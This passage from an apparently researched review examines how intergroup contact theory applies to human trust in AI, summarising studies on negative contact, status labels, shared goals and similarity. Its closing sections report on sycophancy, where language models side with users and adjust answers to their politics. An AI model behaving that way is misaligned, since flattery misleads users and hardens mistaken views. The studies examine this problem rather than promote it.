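Researchers have compared good and bad contact between human groups much more thoroughly. *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* (Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) combined 238 samples totalling 152,985 people. On average, positive contact had a correlation of 0.23 with lower prejudice (about 0.47 standard deviations), and negative contact had a correlation of 0.37 with higher prejudice (about 0.80). But these are correlations, and people who already dislike a group may be quicker to take offence at its members and so report more bad encounters.

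Paolini and colleagues suggest that people tend to avoid further encounters after a bad one, so their first impression remains. After a good encounter they tend to return, and later encounters correct the first impression. This explanation does not require people to dwell on bad encounters.

The same process could produce undertrust in AI. Suppose 100 people each try a system that gets 80 per cent of questions right. Twenty of them get a wrong answer on their first try and never return, so they have seen only that wrong answer. The other 80 keep using the system until they know its true accuracy. If people estimate accuracy from what they have seen, the average estimate will be 64 per cent (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 0). That is 16 points too low, even though nobody gave wrong answers more weight than right ones.

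The example assumes that people notice wrong answers. If the unlucky 20 believe what they read, they will have no reason to leave and may come to trust the system too much. Many of a chatbot's mistakes are hard to spot, so people probably get some wrong answers without having a bad experience.

If this explanation is right, the gap between the effects of bad and good contact, with bad contact having the stronger effect, should be larger when people are free to leave. Paolini and colleagues tested this with eight indicators of how much choice people had. With more choice, the gap was larger on four indicators, about the same on two and smaller on two.

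The most direct test of the explanation, comparing contact that people could opt out of with contact they could not, was one of the two that went against it. When people could not opt out, the effect of negative contact was 0.49 and that of positive contact was 0.19 (on a scale close to that of correlations). When they could, the effects were 0.38 and 0.26. Only seven samples measured negative contact that people could not avoid, so this result doesn't refute the explanation, but the support for it is weaker than the overall count suggests.

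Other researchers question how much negative contact matters overall. *Differential effects of positive versus negative contact* reports three experiments in which a member of another student group, secretly working for the researchers, gave participants feedback during a cooperative task. Making good feedback better changed attitudes more than making bad feedback worse. *Does negative contact undermine attempts to improve intergroup relations*, a 2021 review, concludes that positive contact is much more common than negative contact. Many mildly good encounters might therefore make up for a few bad ones, though researchers can't work out from correlations how many it would take.

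The idea that people stop sampling leads to a testable prediction about AI. Employees who have to use a system at work cannot leave after one bad answer, so their trust should end up closer to the system's actual record than the trust of people who tried it once at home and gave up.

### Danes before and after ChatGPT

Surveys can show how opinion changed as millions of people started using chatbots. In *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in central Denmark in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT launched, and surveyed 5,899 of them again in 2024. The respondents were 65 on average, and about half had diabetes.

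By 2024, one in five had tried ChatGPT. The table shows, in per cent, what people in each group thought about using AI in healthcare.

| Opinion | Tried ChatGPT: 2022 | Tried ChatGPT: 2024 | Never tried it: 2022 | Never tried it: 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits greater than risks | 61.5 | 55.7 | 35.1 | 29.3 |
| Benefits and risks equal | 16.9 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Risks greater than benefits | 2.7 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
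| Don't know | 18.9 | 17.2 | 42.7 | 45.1 |

In 2024, people who had tried ChatGPT were nearly twice as likely as those who hadn't to see mainly benefits in AI. But the gap between the two groups was just as wide in 2022, before any of them could have used it. People who already liked the idea of AI were more likely to try ChatGPT, so a survey from 2024 alone could have made it look as if using it had improved their views.

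The share who saw mainly benefits also fell by 5.8 percentage points, both among people who had tried ChatGPT and among those who had not. The share who saw mainly risks rose in both groups, slightly more among those who had tried it.

Isaksen and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion by comparing people who had given the same answer in 2022. Among people who had answered "don't know", 29 per cent of those who then tried ChatGPT came to see mainly benefits, compared with 14 per cent of those who had not tried it. Among people who had seen mainly benefits in 2022, 71 per cent of those who tried ChatGPT still did in 2024, compared with 52 per cent of those who had not.

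Both sets of figures are correct. The people who tried ChatGPT included far more who were already positive in 2022, so more of them could become less positive. Comparing people who started with the same opinion is usually better, and Isaksen and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes. But a single survey answer is a crude way to match people. Someone who answered "don't know" in 2022 and later tried a new chatbot was probably more curious about technology than someone who gave the same answer and never tried one. Trying ChatGPT may have made some undecided people more positive, but this survey cannot show that it did.

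### Why use and trust can move apart

Like the Danish respondents, the British public became warier of AI. Isaksen and colleagues cite a government survey in which people grew more pessimistic about AI's effect on society between 2021 and 2023, partly because of worries about data and privacy. A chatbot's good answers don't resolve worries about who keeps the conversation. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* cites a 2025 global survey by Gillespie and colleagues in which more than half of users reported low trust in AI.

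People can use AI more without trusting it more, for instance when an employer installs a system or when a system saves them enough time to make up for its mistakes.

Such surveys don't show that using AI makes people distrust it, though, because average trust among users can fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20 enthusiasts start using chatbots in the first year and rate their trust in them at 8 out of 10. The next year, 40 more cautious people start using them and rate their trust at 5. The average among users drops from 8 to 6, even though the enthusiasts' rating is still 8. Surveying the same people twice, as Isaksen and colleagues did, avoids this particular problem.

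Trust in AI is also hard to compare over time because the products change. Danes who answered a question about AI in 2022 and again in 2024 were judging different technology under the same name, after two years of news about it. Their trust could therefore become better or worse calibrated without rising or falling. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 70 per cent of the time trusts it too much if it is right 60 per cent of the time, and too little if an update raises that to 80. Unless researchers also measure accuracy, they cannot tell from a survey whether falling trust is a correction or a mistake. The Danish question is also less directly related to chatbot accuracy, because it asked about benefits and risks in healthcare, while most people who had tried ChatGPT had presumably used it for other things.

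### Official backing

Few people can test a benefits algorithm or a diagnostic system for themselves, so they must rely partly on the institutions that use it. Support from authorities, one of Allport's four conditions, therefore looks especially promising for AI.

In Longoni and colleagues' experiments, the failing algorithm always had a kind of official backing because a government agency had chosen to use it. People still expected the next agency's algorithm to fail. Some parents read about an algorithm's failure and were asked about applying for family benefits calculated by an algorithm in their own state. Others read about a human failure and were asked about benefits calculated by a person. The first group also said they were less likely to apply, by about 0.55 standard deviations. If people acted on such answers, families could miss out on money because of another state's mistake.

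More specific backing, with a person making the final decision, did seem to help. In one experiment, people read about a failed algorithm in Michigan and then judged a new one in Ohio. They rated its likelihood of error at 5.39 out of 7 when it would make the final decision, and 4.30 when it would only assist a person who did. The lower rating was about the same as the 4.60 given to a person working alone by participants who had read about a human failure.

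Longoni and colleagues conclude that human oversight stops people from generalising the failure. But an algorithm with a supervisor is a different arrangement from the one that failed, and people may sensibly expect two checks to catch more errors than one. Whether they do depends on the supervisor, and participants learned nothing about how often this one would spot a mistake. An agency that announced human oversight but gave each official only a few seconds per case would gain public trust that the oversight didn't justify.

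To find out whether official backing improves calibration, researchers would have to vary the endorsement and the system's accuracy separately.

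## Equal status and shared goals: AI as tool, teammate or superior

Many companies now describe AI systems as teammates or employees. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft. Of these, 31 per cent said their organisation's leaders presented AI this way, and 23 per cent said their organisation's charts included AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The word "teammate" usually suggests both equal status and common goals, so experiments that call an AI a teammate tend to change both conditions at once.

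### Who decides and who knows more

Status within a task depends on who makes the decision, who can overrule it and who seems more competent. Even among people, the same person doesn't always have all three. A new government minister can overrule a civil servant who knows far more about the subject. Wiles and colleagues use the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to approve something, and real authority, the effective control that comes from having the information. A manager who signs whatever an AI drafts has formal authority but little real authority.

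A chatbot may be more competent than its user at some tasks, but the user has more authority in all of them. For example, a user whose chatbot is better at tax law still gives the instructions and can ignore the answers. "Tool", "peer" and "boss" therefore each describe only part of the relationship.

Equal status may not be desirable when the user and the AI differ in accuracy. Suppose both answer the same two-option questions, and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and the user 60 per cent. If the user gives both opinions equal weight and settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the final answers will be right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if the user always deferred to the AI. On another task, where the user is right 90 per cent of the time and the AI 60 per cent, equal weight gives 75 per cent, so the user would do better alone. Calibrated trust would therefore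 give the AI higher status than the user on the first task and lower status on the second.

Equal status could still help users calibrate their trust if it made them reconsider their disagreements with the AI instead of deferring to it or dismissing its answer. Most experiments on status have not measured this.

### Early experiments with robots and computers

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004) had 292 students collect parts in a mock depot with a partner called Chip, who was a man, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot. The man also operated both robots from another room. The students read out a list of parts and Chip told them which drawers to open. Written instructions described Chip as the student's subordinate, peer or supervisor, but Chip followed the same script in all three roles.

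The table gives the average scores for students who worked with either robot. The reliance scale runs from 1 to 5, and the other scales run from 1 to 7.

| Robot presented as | Reliance | Student's sense of responsibility | Credit given to robot | Blame put on robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 4.51 | 4.94 | 4.47 | 3.13 |
| Peer | 4.60 | 4.80 | 4.39 | 3.07 |
| Supervisor | 4.41 | 4.74 | 4.08 | 3.83 |

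Calling the robot a supervisor made no significant difference to how much students relied on it or how responsible they felt. But they gave a robot supervisor less credit and more blame, by about half a standard deviation. Hinds and colleagues suggest that people resent a supervisor who has no greater skill or authority to justify the title. A current AI model might have greater skill, so this result may not apply to it.

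The measure of reliance also limits what the experiment can show about calibration, because it cannot detect overtrust. It recorded whether students consulted Chip when something went wrong and Chip had better information, so more reliance was always better. Hinds and colleagues deliberately focused on underreliance because they considered it the more pressing problem with robots.

Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested shared goals more directly. They asked 56 students to rank 12 items by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then compared rankings with a computer, discussed the items with it and made a final ranking. They told half of the students that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation, and the rest that they would be evaluated on their own work alone. Separately, they assigned half of the students to a "blue team" with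 a "blue computer", while the others worked as individuals with a "green computer".

Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team. They rated the computer's information as better and friendlier, although it was identical for everyone, and they moved their rankings closer to the computer's. The effect on their rankings, calculated from the published statistics, was about 0.9 standard deviations. The team name had no significant effect on any measure.

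The program generated the computer's ranking from the student's own ranking by a fixed rule, without considering what would help someone survive. Whichever item a student ranked second, whether the mirror or the vodka, the computer ranked fifth. Moving closer to the computer's ranking therefore gave students no systematic advantage. Believing that they shared a result with the computer made students rely on it more, although it gave them no better reason to do so.

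Nass and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect of the team name, although they argue that their sample was large enough to show that it did not matter. With 28 students on each side of the comparison, only a difference of more than about half a standard deviation would have been significant. Fraune and colleagues later found that people favoured robots on their own team over humans on the other team. Belonging to the same team can therefore matter more than being human, at least when there is another team to compare with. However, people who favour a robot may not believe its advice.

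### Documents drafted by ALEX-3

Recent experiments have applied similar labels to language models. Wiles and colleagues gave managers 20 minutes to find errors in five documents, which were budgets for finance managers and job descriptions for human resources managers. Some read that they had used an AI tool to produce the documents. Others read that the documents came from ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, or from Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same under all three descriptions.

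Among all 813 managers in the analysis, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome. Effects appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts. The table shows the average when drafts came from an AI tool and the estimated change when they came from an AI employee.

| Outcome | AI not on chart: tool | Change for employee | AI on chart: tool | Change for employee |
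|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.49 | +0.015 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Requested another review (%) | 45 | −3.1 | 50 | +22.1 |
| Responsibility assigned to self (%) | 62 | +0.5 | 51 | −9.3 |
| Responsibility assigned to AI (%) | 12 | +1.7 | 19 | +8.4 |

Review accuracy combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their corrections that were justified. Among managers with AI on their charts, both shares fell when they thought an AI employee had written the drafts. Their accuracy did not fall when they thought a human employee had written the drafts, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the decline.

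Only about 190 managers, or just over 60 per label, had AI on their charts, if they made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey. Their employers had also chosen to put AI on the chart, so these managers may differ in other ways. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI, and none produced the same pattern.

Besides status, the descriptions differed in how long the system had been in use. Finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. Managers have good reason to check a new tool more carefully than an assistant with a six-month record, so some of the difference in results may come from how established the system seemed.

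More requests for another review might be a good sign, because managers who had checked an AI employee's work less well may have known it. Managers earned a bonus for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost money if the review was unnecessary. They may also have been passing the work on to somebody else. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, which summarises the study, also reports that treating AI agents as employees did not increase adoption of AI.

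### Who takes responsibility

In Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues' *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), having an AI teammate made people accept more responsibility. In four studies with about 1,800 participants, the researchers described a two-member team that made a mistake while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not show which member had caused it.

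When participants in the first study imagined themselves on the team, they assigned themselves 48 out of 100 points of responsibility with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. Across all the studies, participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points when the teammate was an AI. They saw the AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose its actions, and this statistically accounted for the effect, while its perceived mental abilities did not.

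This result may be compatible with the finding that managers assigned more responsibility to an AI employee, because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues compared an AI employee with an AI tool. People might blame an AI teammate less than a human colleague but more than a tool. The loan studies also used imagined scenarios, were not preregistered, and did not test whether people who felt more responsible checked the AI's work more carefully.

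Hinds and colleagues found almost no correlation between how responsible students felt and how much they relied on Chip (−0.06). More responsibility may encourage people to check advice, but they can feel fully responsible for a result and still follow bad advice.

Designers and developers interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) worried about who would answer for mistakes. When a language model began to feel like a collaborator, one said, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore." Some delayed or avoided using technically capable systems because they couldn't establish who was accountable. They were more comfortable treating a model as a teammate for brainstorming, where people still had to interpret its suggestions. Calling an AI a teammate could therefore reduce its use in some organisations and lead people to check its work less in others.

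### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested labels outside the workplace. Three groups each watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video.

In an experiment with 470 people, a video presenting language models as companions led viewers to attribute more thoughts and feelings to the models. But a video presenting them as tools produced more trust in their answers, averaging 4.77 out of 7 compared with 4.31 after the companion video. People may trust a tool more because it has a clear purpose, even if they feel less close to it.

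A second experiment measured reliance in 604 people. They answered eight difficult factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional AI whose answers came from GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, and the video made no significant difference overall.

Participants agreed with Theta 71 per cent of the time when it was right and 80 per cent when it was wrong, although this difference was not quite significant. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers from Theta, that works out at roughly 45 per cent correct for participants, slightly worse than guessing. They may have had mistaken beliefs that matched some of Theta's errors.

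The machine video did make people more cautious about self-contradictory answers. They followed 57 per cent of these, compared with an average of 62 per cent across all four groups. In ordinary use, this caution could improve calibration, because a contradiction means at least one statement is wrong. But in this experiment, half of the self-contradictory answers reached the right conclusion, so rejecting more of them would not by itself have improved anyone's score.

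Neither experiment supports a simple ranking in which people trust a companion most and a machine least. The label that made language models seem most human did not produce the most trust, and people's reliance hardly changed from one label to another.

People may also call an AI a teammate without finding it very useful. In *Out of sync* (2026), student teams worked for five weeks with one of two AI agents. Students rated the "Supportive Agent" less helpful than the "Cognitive Agent", but those who worked with it used more words associated with teammates and peers. The estimated difference in vocabulary was 1.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 2.12, so the true difference could be anywhere from very small to very large.

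### Working for an AI

Few experiments have given an AI real authority over people. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) did so in the computer game Minecraft, where 382 players each had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, for which the player earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents, respectively.

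Some players had a human manager and others had an AI that followed evaluation rules designed by people. The AI was a specially trained evaluator, not a language model. It paid an average of 18 cents per attempt, while human managers paid 29 cents. Players nevertheless rated the AI's decisions as equally fair on average and stayed just as motivated.

Dong and colleagues suggest that people react less emotionally to an AI's judgement because they see it as impartial and unintentional. Players' views of fairness depended strongly on whether a human manager rated their skill below, at or above their own assessment. These differences were less than half as large when an AI gave the rating.

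But players could not compare their pay with what another manager would have given them. The AI almost never rated anyone advanced, which explains the lower pay, but it also rated only 11 per cent of attempts beginner-level, compared with 23 per cent for human managers, so fewer players earned nothing. Accepting the AI's decisions was therefore different from knowingly accepting a 40 per cent pay cut.

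Players were less accepting of another AI manager, which was trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos. It rated 47 per cent of attempts as beginner-level and paid only 11 cents on average, and players found it less fair and became less motivated. Whether people accept an AI's authority seems to depend on what it decides, although the lower pay and the different evaluation method make it hard to tell what players objected to.

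The weaker response to disagreement may be the more worrying result for calibration. A player's opinion of their own skill may be wrong, but it is some evidence of whether a rating is accurate. If people pay less attention to it when an AI is in charge, they may be slower to notice the AI's bad judgements.

### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

A shared goal is easiest to study when people also have a reason to abandon it. Economists do this with games in which players earn points they can exchange for money. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared 600 players in Japan with 604 from an earlier American study. The Japanese data come from 2021, so both datasets predate current chatbots.

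In one game, the first player can stop immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player choose the outcome. The second player can then give them 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The first player has to trust the second to let them choose, while the second takes no risk and only decides whether to repay that trust.

In the United States, 78 per cent of first players trusted an AI, and 74 per cent trusted another person. The researchers had programmed the AI to cooperate as often as human second players did, which was 75 per cent of the time. Trusting it therefore earned an average of about 52 points, compared with a guaranteed 30 for not trusting it.

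Among American second players whose partner had trusted them, 75 per cent repaid a human but only 34 per cent repaid an AI. At that rate, an AI that trusted an American would earn about 24 points on average, less than it would earn by ending the game immediately. Yet 83 per cent of the players had predicted that the AI would cooperate rather than act selfishly.

Japanese second players repaid 66 per cent of humans and 56 per cent of AIs. Karpus and colleagues conclude that the exploitation found in the United States is absent in Japan, but the gap may have been too small to detect. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States. Japanese players who exploited an AI also felt more guilt than Americans who did so, averaging 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

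Exploiting an AI may be reasonable if the player believes that it cannot be harmed and has no use for money. But Americans trusted the AI to cooperate without feeling much obligation to cooperate in return, whereas friendly contact between people usually involves both trust and obligation. Researchers would have missed this difference if they had asked only whether participants expected the AI to cooperate.

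The pattern extends beyond these two games. *The art of compensation*, a 2024 paper on mixed groups of people and machines, cites a review of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when some of the players were artificial.

In newer experiments with language models, how much people cooperated depended on how the AI behaved. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. They knew whether each partner was a human or an AI. They cooperated with agents designed to act fairly about as much as with other humans, but less with selfish agents and less with agents that consistently cooperated.

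Perhaps people see little reason to cooperate with a partner that will cooperate whatever they do. If so, an AI that always gives way to the user may gain little cooperation. An agent that acts fairly resembles an equal more than a servant, but it's unclear whether people would be better at judging its factual answers.

### Goals that people only believe they share

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI supervisor programmed to keep workers productive and satisfied. Workers might feel that they and the supervisor share a goal, but the supervisor pursues it only because the employer wants a productive workforce. If the employer stopped valuing satisfaction, the supervisor's instructions could change while its manner stayed the same.

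The desert experiment shows how easy it is to create a belief in shared goals. The computer had no stake in the evaluation, and the students only had to hear that they and the computer would be evaluated together. Nass and colleagues suggested that designers could use this effect by changing "just the user's perception of the interaction". Doing so could increase trust in an inaccurate system just as well as in an accurate one.

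Information about the system's actual goals could be more useful. Suppose a shopping assistant makes 100 recommendations. Its owner earns a commission on 50 of them, and 25 of those are good choices for the customer. Of the other 50, 45 are good. Customers who believe the assistant works only for them may accept all 100, including the 30 bad ones. If they knew which products earned a commission, they could check those 50 and might catch up to 25 of the 30 bad ones.

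Telling customers that "we're on the same team" would make them more willing to accept every recommendation, including those where their interests and the owner's differ most, without helping them find these errors.

### When joint work exposes errors

Cooperation could also correct the overtrust that a friendly label creates. People who work with an AI see more of its work than people who only hear about it, and they have a reason to care whether that work is right because they share the result.

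Chen and colleagues found some evidence for this. People who had seen the companion video rated language models' mental abilities, such as reasoning and remembering, at 5.83 out of 7 if they had not yet used Theta's answers, and 5.41 if they had. After the tool video, the ratings were 5.33 and 4.79. Using the answers seems to have made people less impressed, as a first conversation with GPT-3.5 did in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment. But Theta was unusually unreliable, and lower ratings of its abilities did not mean people could tell which answers were wrong.

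*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, comes closer to measuring calibration. It counts missed opportunities to use the AI's help (3.9 per cent) and cases where the AI misled people (1.7 per cent). It describes people's reliance on the AI as imperfectly calibrated but improving. It also cites a 2019 finding that teams perform better when people understand the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even if the AI becomes no more accurate.

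This benefit of joint work probably depends on how soon people discover mistakes. People taking a quiz can usually learn the right answer within seconds, but a bank may take years to find out that an AI has been rejecting good applicants. By then, the people who worked with it may have come to trust it.

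## Perceived similarity and agreement

Similarity has a place in Allport's theory, though it is not one of his four conditions. He expected good contact to help members of the two groups discover common interests and a common humanity they had not suspected. Psychologists have separately studied the similarity-attraction effect, the tendency to like people who resemble oneself. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) cites meta-analyses that link attraction to similarity in personal traits and to perceived similarity in attitudes.

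Allport's account assumes that the similarity existed before the two sides met. For example, neighbours from different groups who discover that they both worry about the same dangerous junction have learned something true about each other. A chatbot can create similarity during the conversation by adopting the user's opinion, and the user may not be able to distinguish this from similarity that already existed.

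### Voices, names and values

The first experiments on similarity used machines far simpler than current AI, so their results are now of historical interest. In 2001, Nass and Lee found that people preferred a computer voice whose personality matched their own. Eder and colleagues describe a later experiment that used a restaurant-ranking task. Dominant people rated a dominant system more highly, and submissive people a submissive one, but the match did not make the system more persuasive.

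Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt tested the effect of a robot's group membership in *Social categorization of social robots* (2011). They showed 78 German students identical pictures of a robot. Half read that it was called Armin and came from Germany, and the rest read that it was called Arman, a typical Turkish name, and came from a Turkish university. Jarrett (2012), in *Robot prejudice*, reports that the students rated Armin as warmer and better designed, attributed more of a mind to it, felt closer to it and were more willing to live with it.

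The students knew only the robot's looks, name and origin, so its behavior cannot explain the higher rating for design. Similarity may not fully explain it either, since some students may have had a higher opinion of German engineering. Jarrett also points out that the experiment did not measure the students' prejudice against Turkish people. In *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception*, people's views of a robot varied with the warmth and competence they associated with its supposed country of origin.

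Teams are a cleaner test because they need not evoke national stereotypes. *Empathy and schadenfreude in human–robot teams* reports four experiments with 361 people, who felt more empathy for teammates and took more pleasure in opponents' misfortunes. The bias was the same whether the other players were humans or robots. However, people can feel empathy for a robot without depending on it, so these results are not direct evidence about trust.

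Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt suggested that a robot sold in several countries might benefit from a brand name that signals membership of the local ingroup. Customers in each country would then see it as one of their own, although the name would not indicate how well the robot worked.

Values seem more relevant to trust than names do. Mehrotra and colleagues found in 2021 that people trusted an agent more when its values resembled their own. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) qualifies this finding with simulations of a person and a robot on a dangerous mission. When the two weighted health differently, trust fell if the risk was high but stayed high if the risk was low. When both were extremely cautious, trust was low despite their similar values, because the robot seemed too cautious.

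### Shared opinions and shared personalities

Eder and colleagues tested similarity with GPT-5, a more recent language model, in a preregistered experiment with 1,000 people in the UK. Each person spent three to five minutes discussing a question with the model, such as whether space exploration is a worthwhile investment. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for or against, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. They had also measured each person's opinion and extroversion.

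People trusted the model more when it shared their opinion. The standardised association was 0.22, meaning roughly that people whose views were one standard deviation closer to the model's gave trust ratings 0.22 standard deviations higher. The association with perceived competence was 0.19. Matching personalities had no such benefit (−0.07 for trust). Introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did, perhaps because two reserved partners struggle to keep a conversation going.

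Oddly, agreement raised ratings of competence even though the same model argued both sides. People may not judge competence separately from agreement. In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), human participants who judged other people tended to merge competence, goodwill and integrity into a single impression of a "good person". An AI that agrees with its user may benefit from a similar impression.

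People also misjudged the model's influence on them. They rated a model that took their side as more persuasive, but their opinions moved further when the model argued against them. Only 3 per cent started at the end of the scale, so most people who agreed with the model could still have moved further in its direction. Part of the difference could be regression to the mean, because people who give a strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, which would look like persuasion by the opposing model.

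### Choosing a fact-checker

Questions of fact test calibration better than debates about space exploration, because researchers can establish who is right. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1, one with left-leaning news sources and instructions and the other with right-leaning ones. In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, checked four with each chatbot and then rated them again.

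Political match between person and chatbot made little difference to how far people followed the chatbot's verdicts. When a chatbot called a true headline true, trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 points. When it called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96. For false headlines, a correct verdict lowered trust by 0.78 points and a wrong one raised it by 0.45. So people partly resisted wrong verdicts on false headlines, but followed wrong verdicts on true headlines about as far as right ones. Match mattered mainly for true headlines that were far from a person's own politics, where a chatbot that seemed politically distant raised trust less than one that seemed closer to the middle.

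In the second experiment, 293 people chose a chatbot after seeing examples of the news outlets each one used. Eighty-nine per cent of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64 per cent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Similarity therefore had a much clearer effect on which adviser people chose than on whether they followed its advice, and an experiment that assigns everyone an adviser cannot measure the effect on choice.

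The choice put conservatives at a slight disadvantage, because the right-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 80 to 86 per cent of true headlines across the two experiments, compared with 88 to 91 per cent for the left-leaning one. The gap depended partly on which sources the researchers had allowed, so it is weak evidence about politically slanted chatbots in general.

Suspicion of bias may matter more than a difference in politics. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that, among 2,144 participants, people were harder to talk out of misconceptions when they perceived a chatbot as politically biased. Resisting the chatbot's correction for this reason is undertrust if the correction is right.

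In Kim and colleagues' experiment with chatbots that played Democrats and Republicans, 27 per cent of participants misjudged whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. A study that compares only the stances researchers assigned to its chatbots may therefore underestimate the effect of perceived agreement.

### Agreement on demand

Researchers fixed the AI's opinions in these experiments, but a commercial chatbot can infer a user's opinions and adjust to them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) tested ChatGPT by entering statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters into its custom instructions and memory, then asking it eight questions on other topics. ChatGPT's answers shifted to fit the politics that the statements implied.

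Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, even when this makes its answers less accurate. A sycophantic system seems similar to any user because it appears to think whatever that user thinks. Eder and colleagues cite research that traces sycophancy to training on human feedback, which rewards models for agreeing with people's stated opinions.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is in personal advice. On everyday questions, 11 models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average. The models included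 GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, which are now old, so rates may differ for current models.

### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves as a Reddit user whom the community had blamed in a dispute. They read a reply that took either their side or the community's. The first experiment also varied whether the reply had a warm or a machine-like tone, and the second varied whether people thought a human or an AI had written it. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which either supported or criticised them over eight turns.

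The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy in points. The two trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. Performance trust is belief in the adviser's capability, and moral trust is belief in its integrity.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
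| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

For real conflicts, the published margins of error imply that sycophantic replies raised performance trust by about 0.3 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by about 0.6. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of people apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 per cent after a sycophantic one.

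In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants did not seem to recognise the flattery. They described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In the second experiment with imagined disputes, sycophancy had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective.

People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a human had, by about 0.6 points for performance and 1.1 points for morality. But this lower trust gave them no detectable protection against the sycophantic reply, which shifted their view of the quarrel by a similar amount whether it was labeled as AI or human. Measuring trust alone would not have revealed this influence.

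The design makes it hard to say how much trust flattery adds. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions in the real conflict as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the gap in trust could come from dislike of the critical one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral baseline, but note that people often read neutral replies as approval.

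Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, either, and a chatbot that condemns every user is no more accurate than one that excuses them all. The imagined disputes are better evidence of misplaced trust, because there people placed more trust in the reply that contradicted the community's verdict. (That verdict is itself only the opinion of one online forum.)

Flattery can also lower trust if it is too obvious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either moved towards their opinion or kept a balanced one, and either praised them or stayed neutral in tone. Moving towards people's opinions raised trust when the tone was neutral, but lowered it when the chatbot also praised them.

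Cheng and colleagues' first experiment fits this pattern. The published estimates imply that siding with the user raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the reply had a machine-like tone, but hardly at all when it had a warm one. Tone did not significantly affect how much the reply changed people's view of the quarrel. Users may therefore become suspicious of effusive flattery but trust more restrained flattery that misleads them just as much.

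### How much agreement is worth

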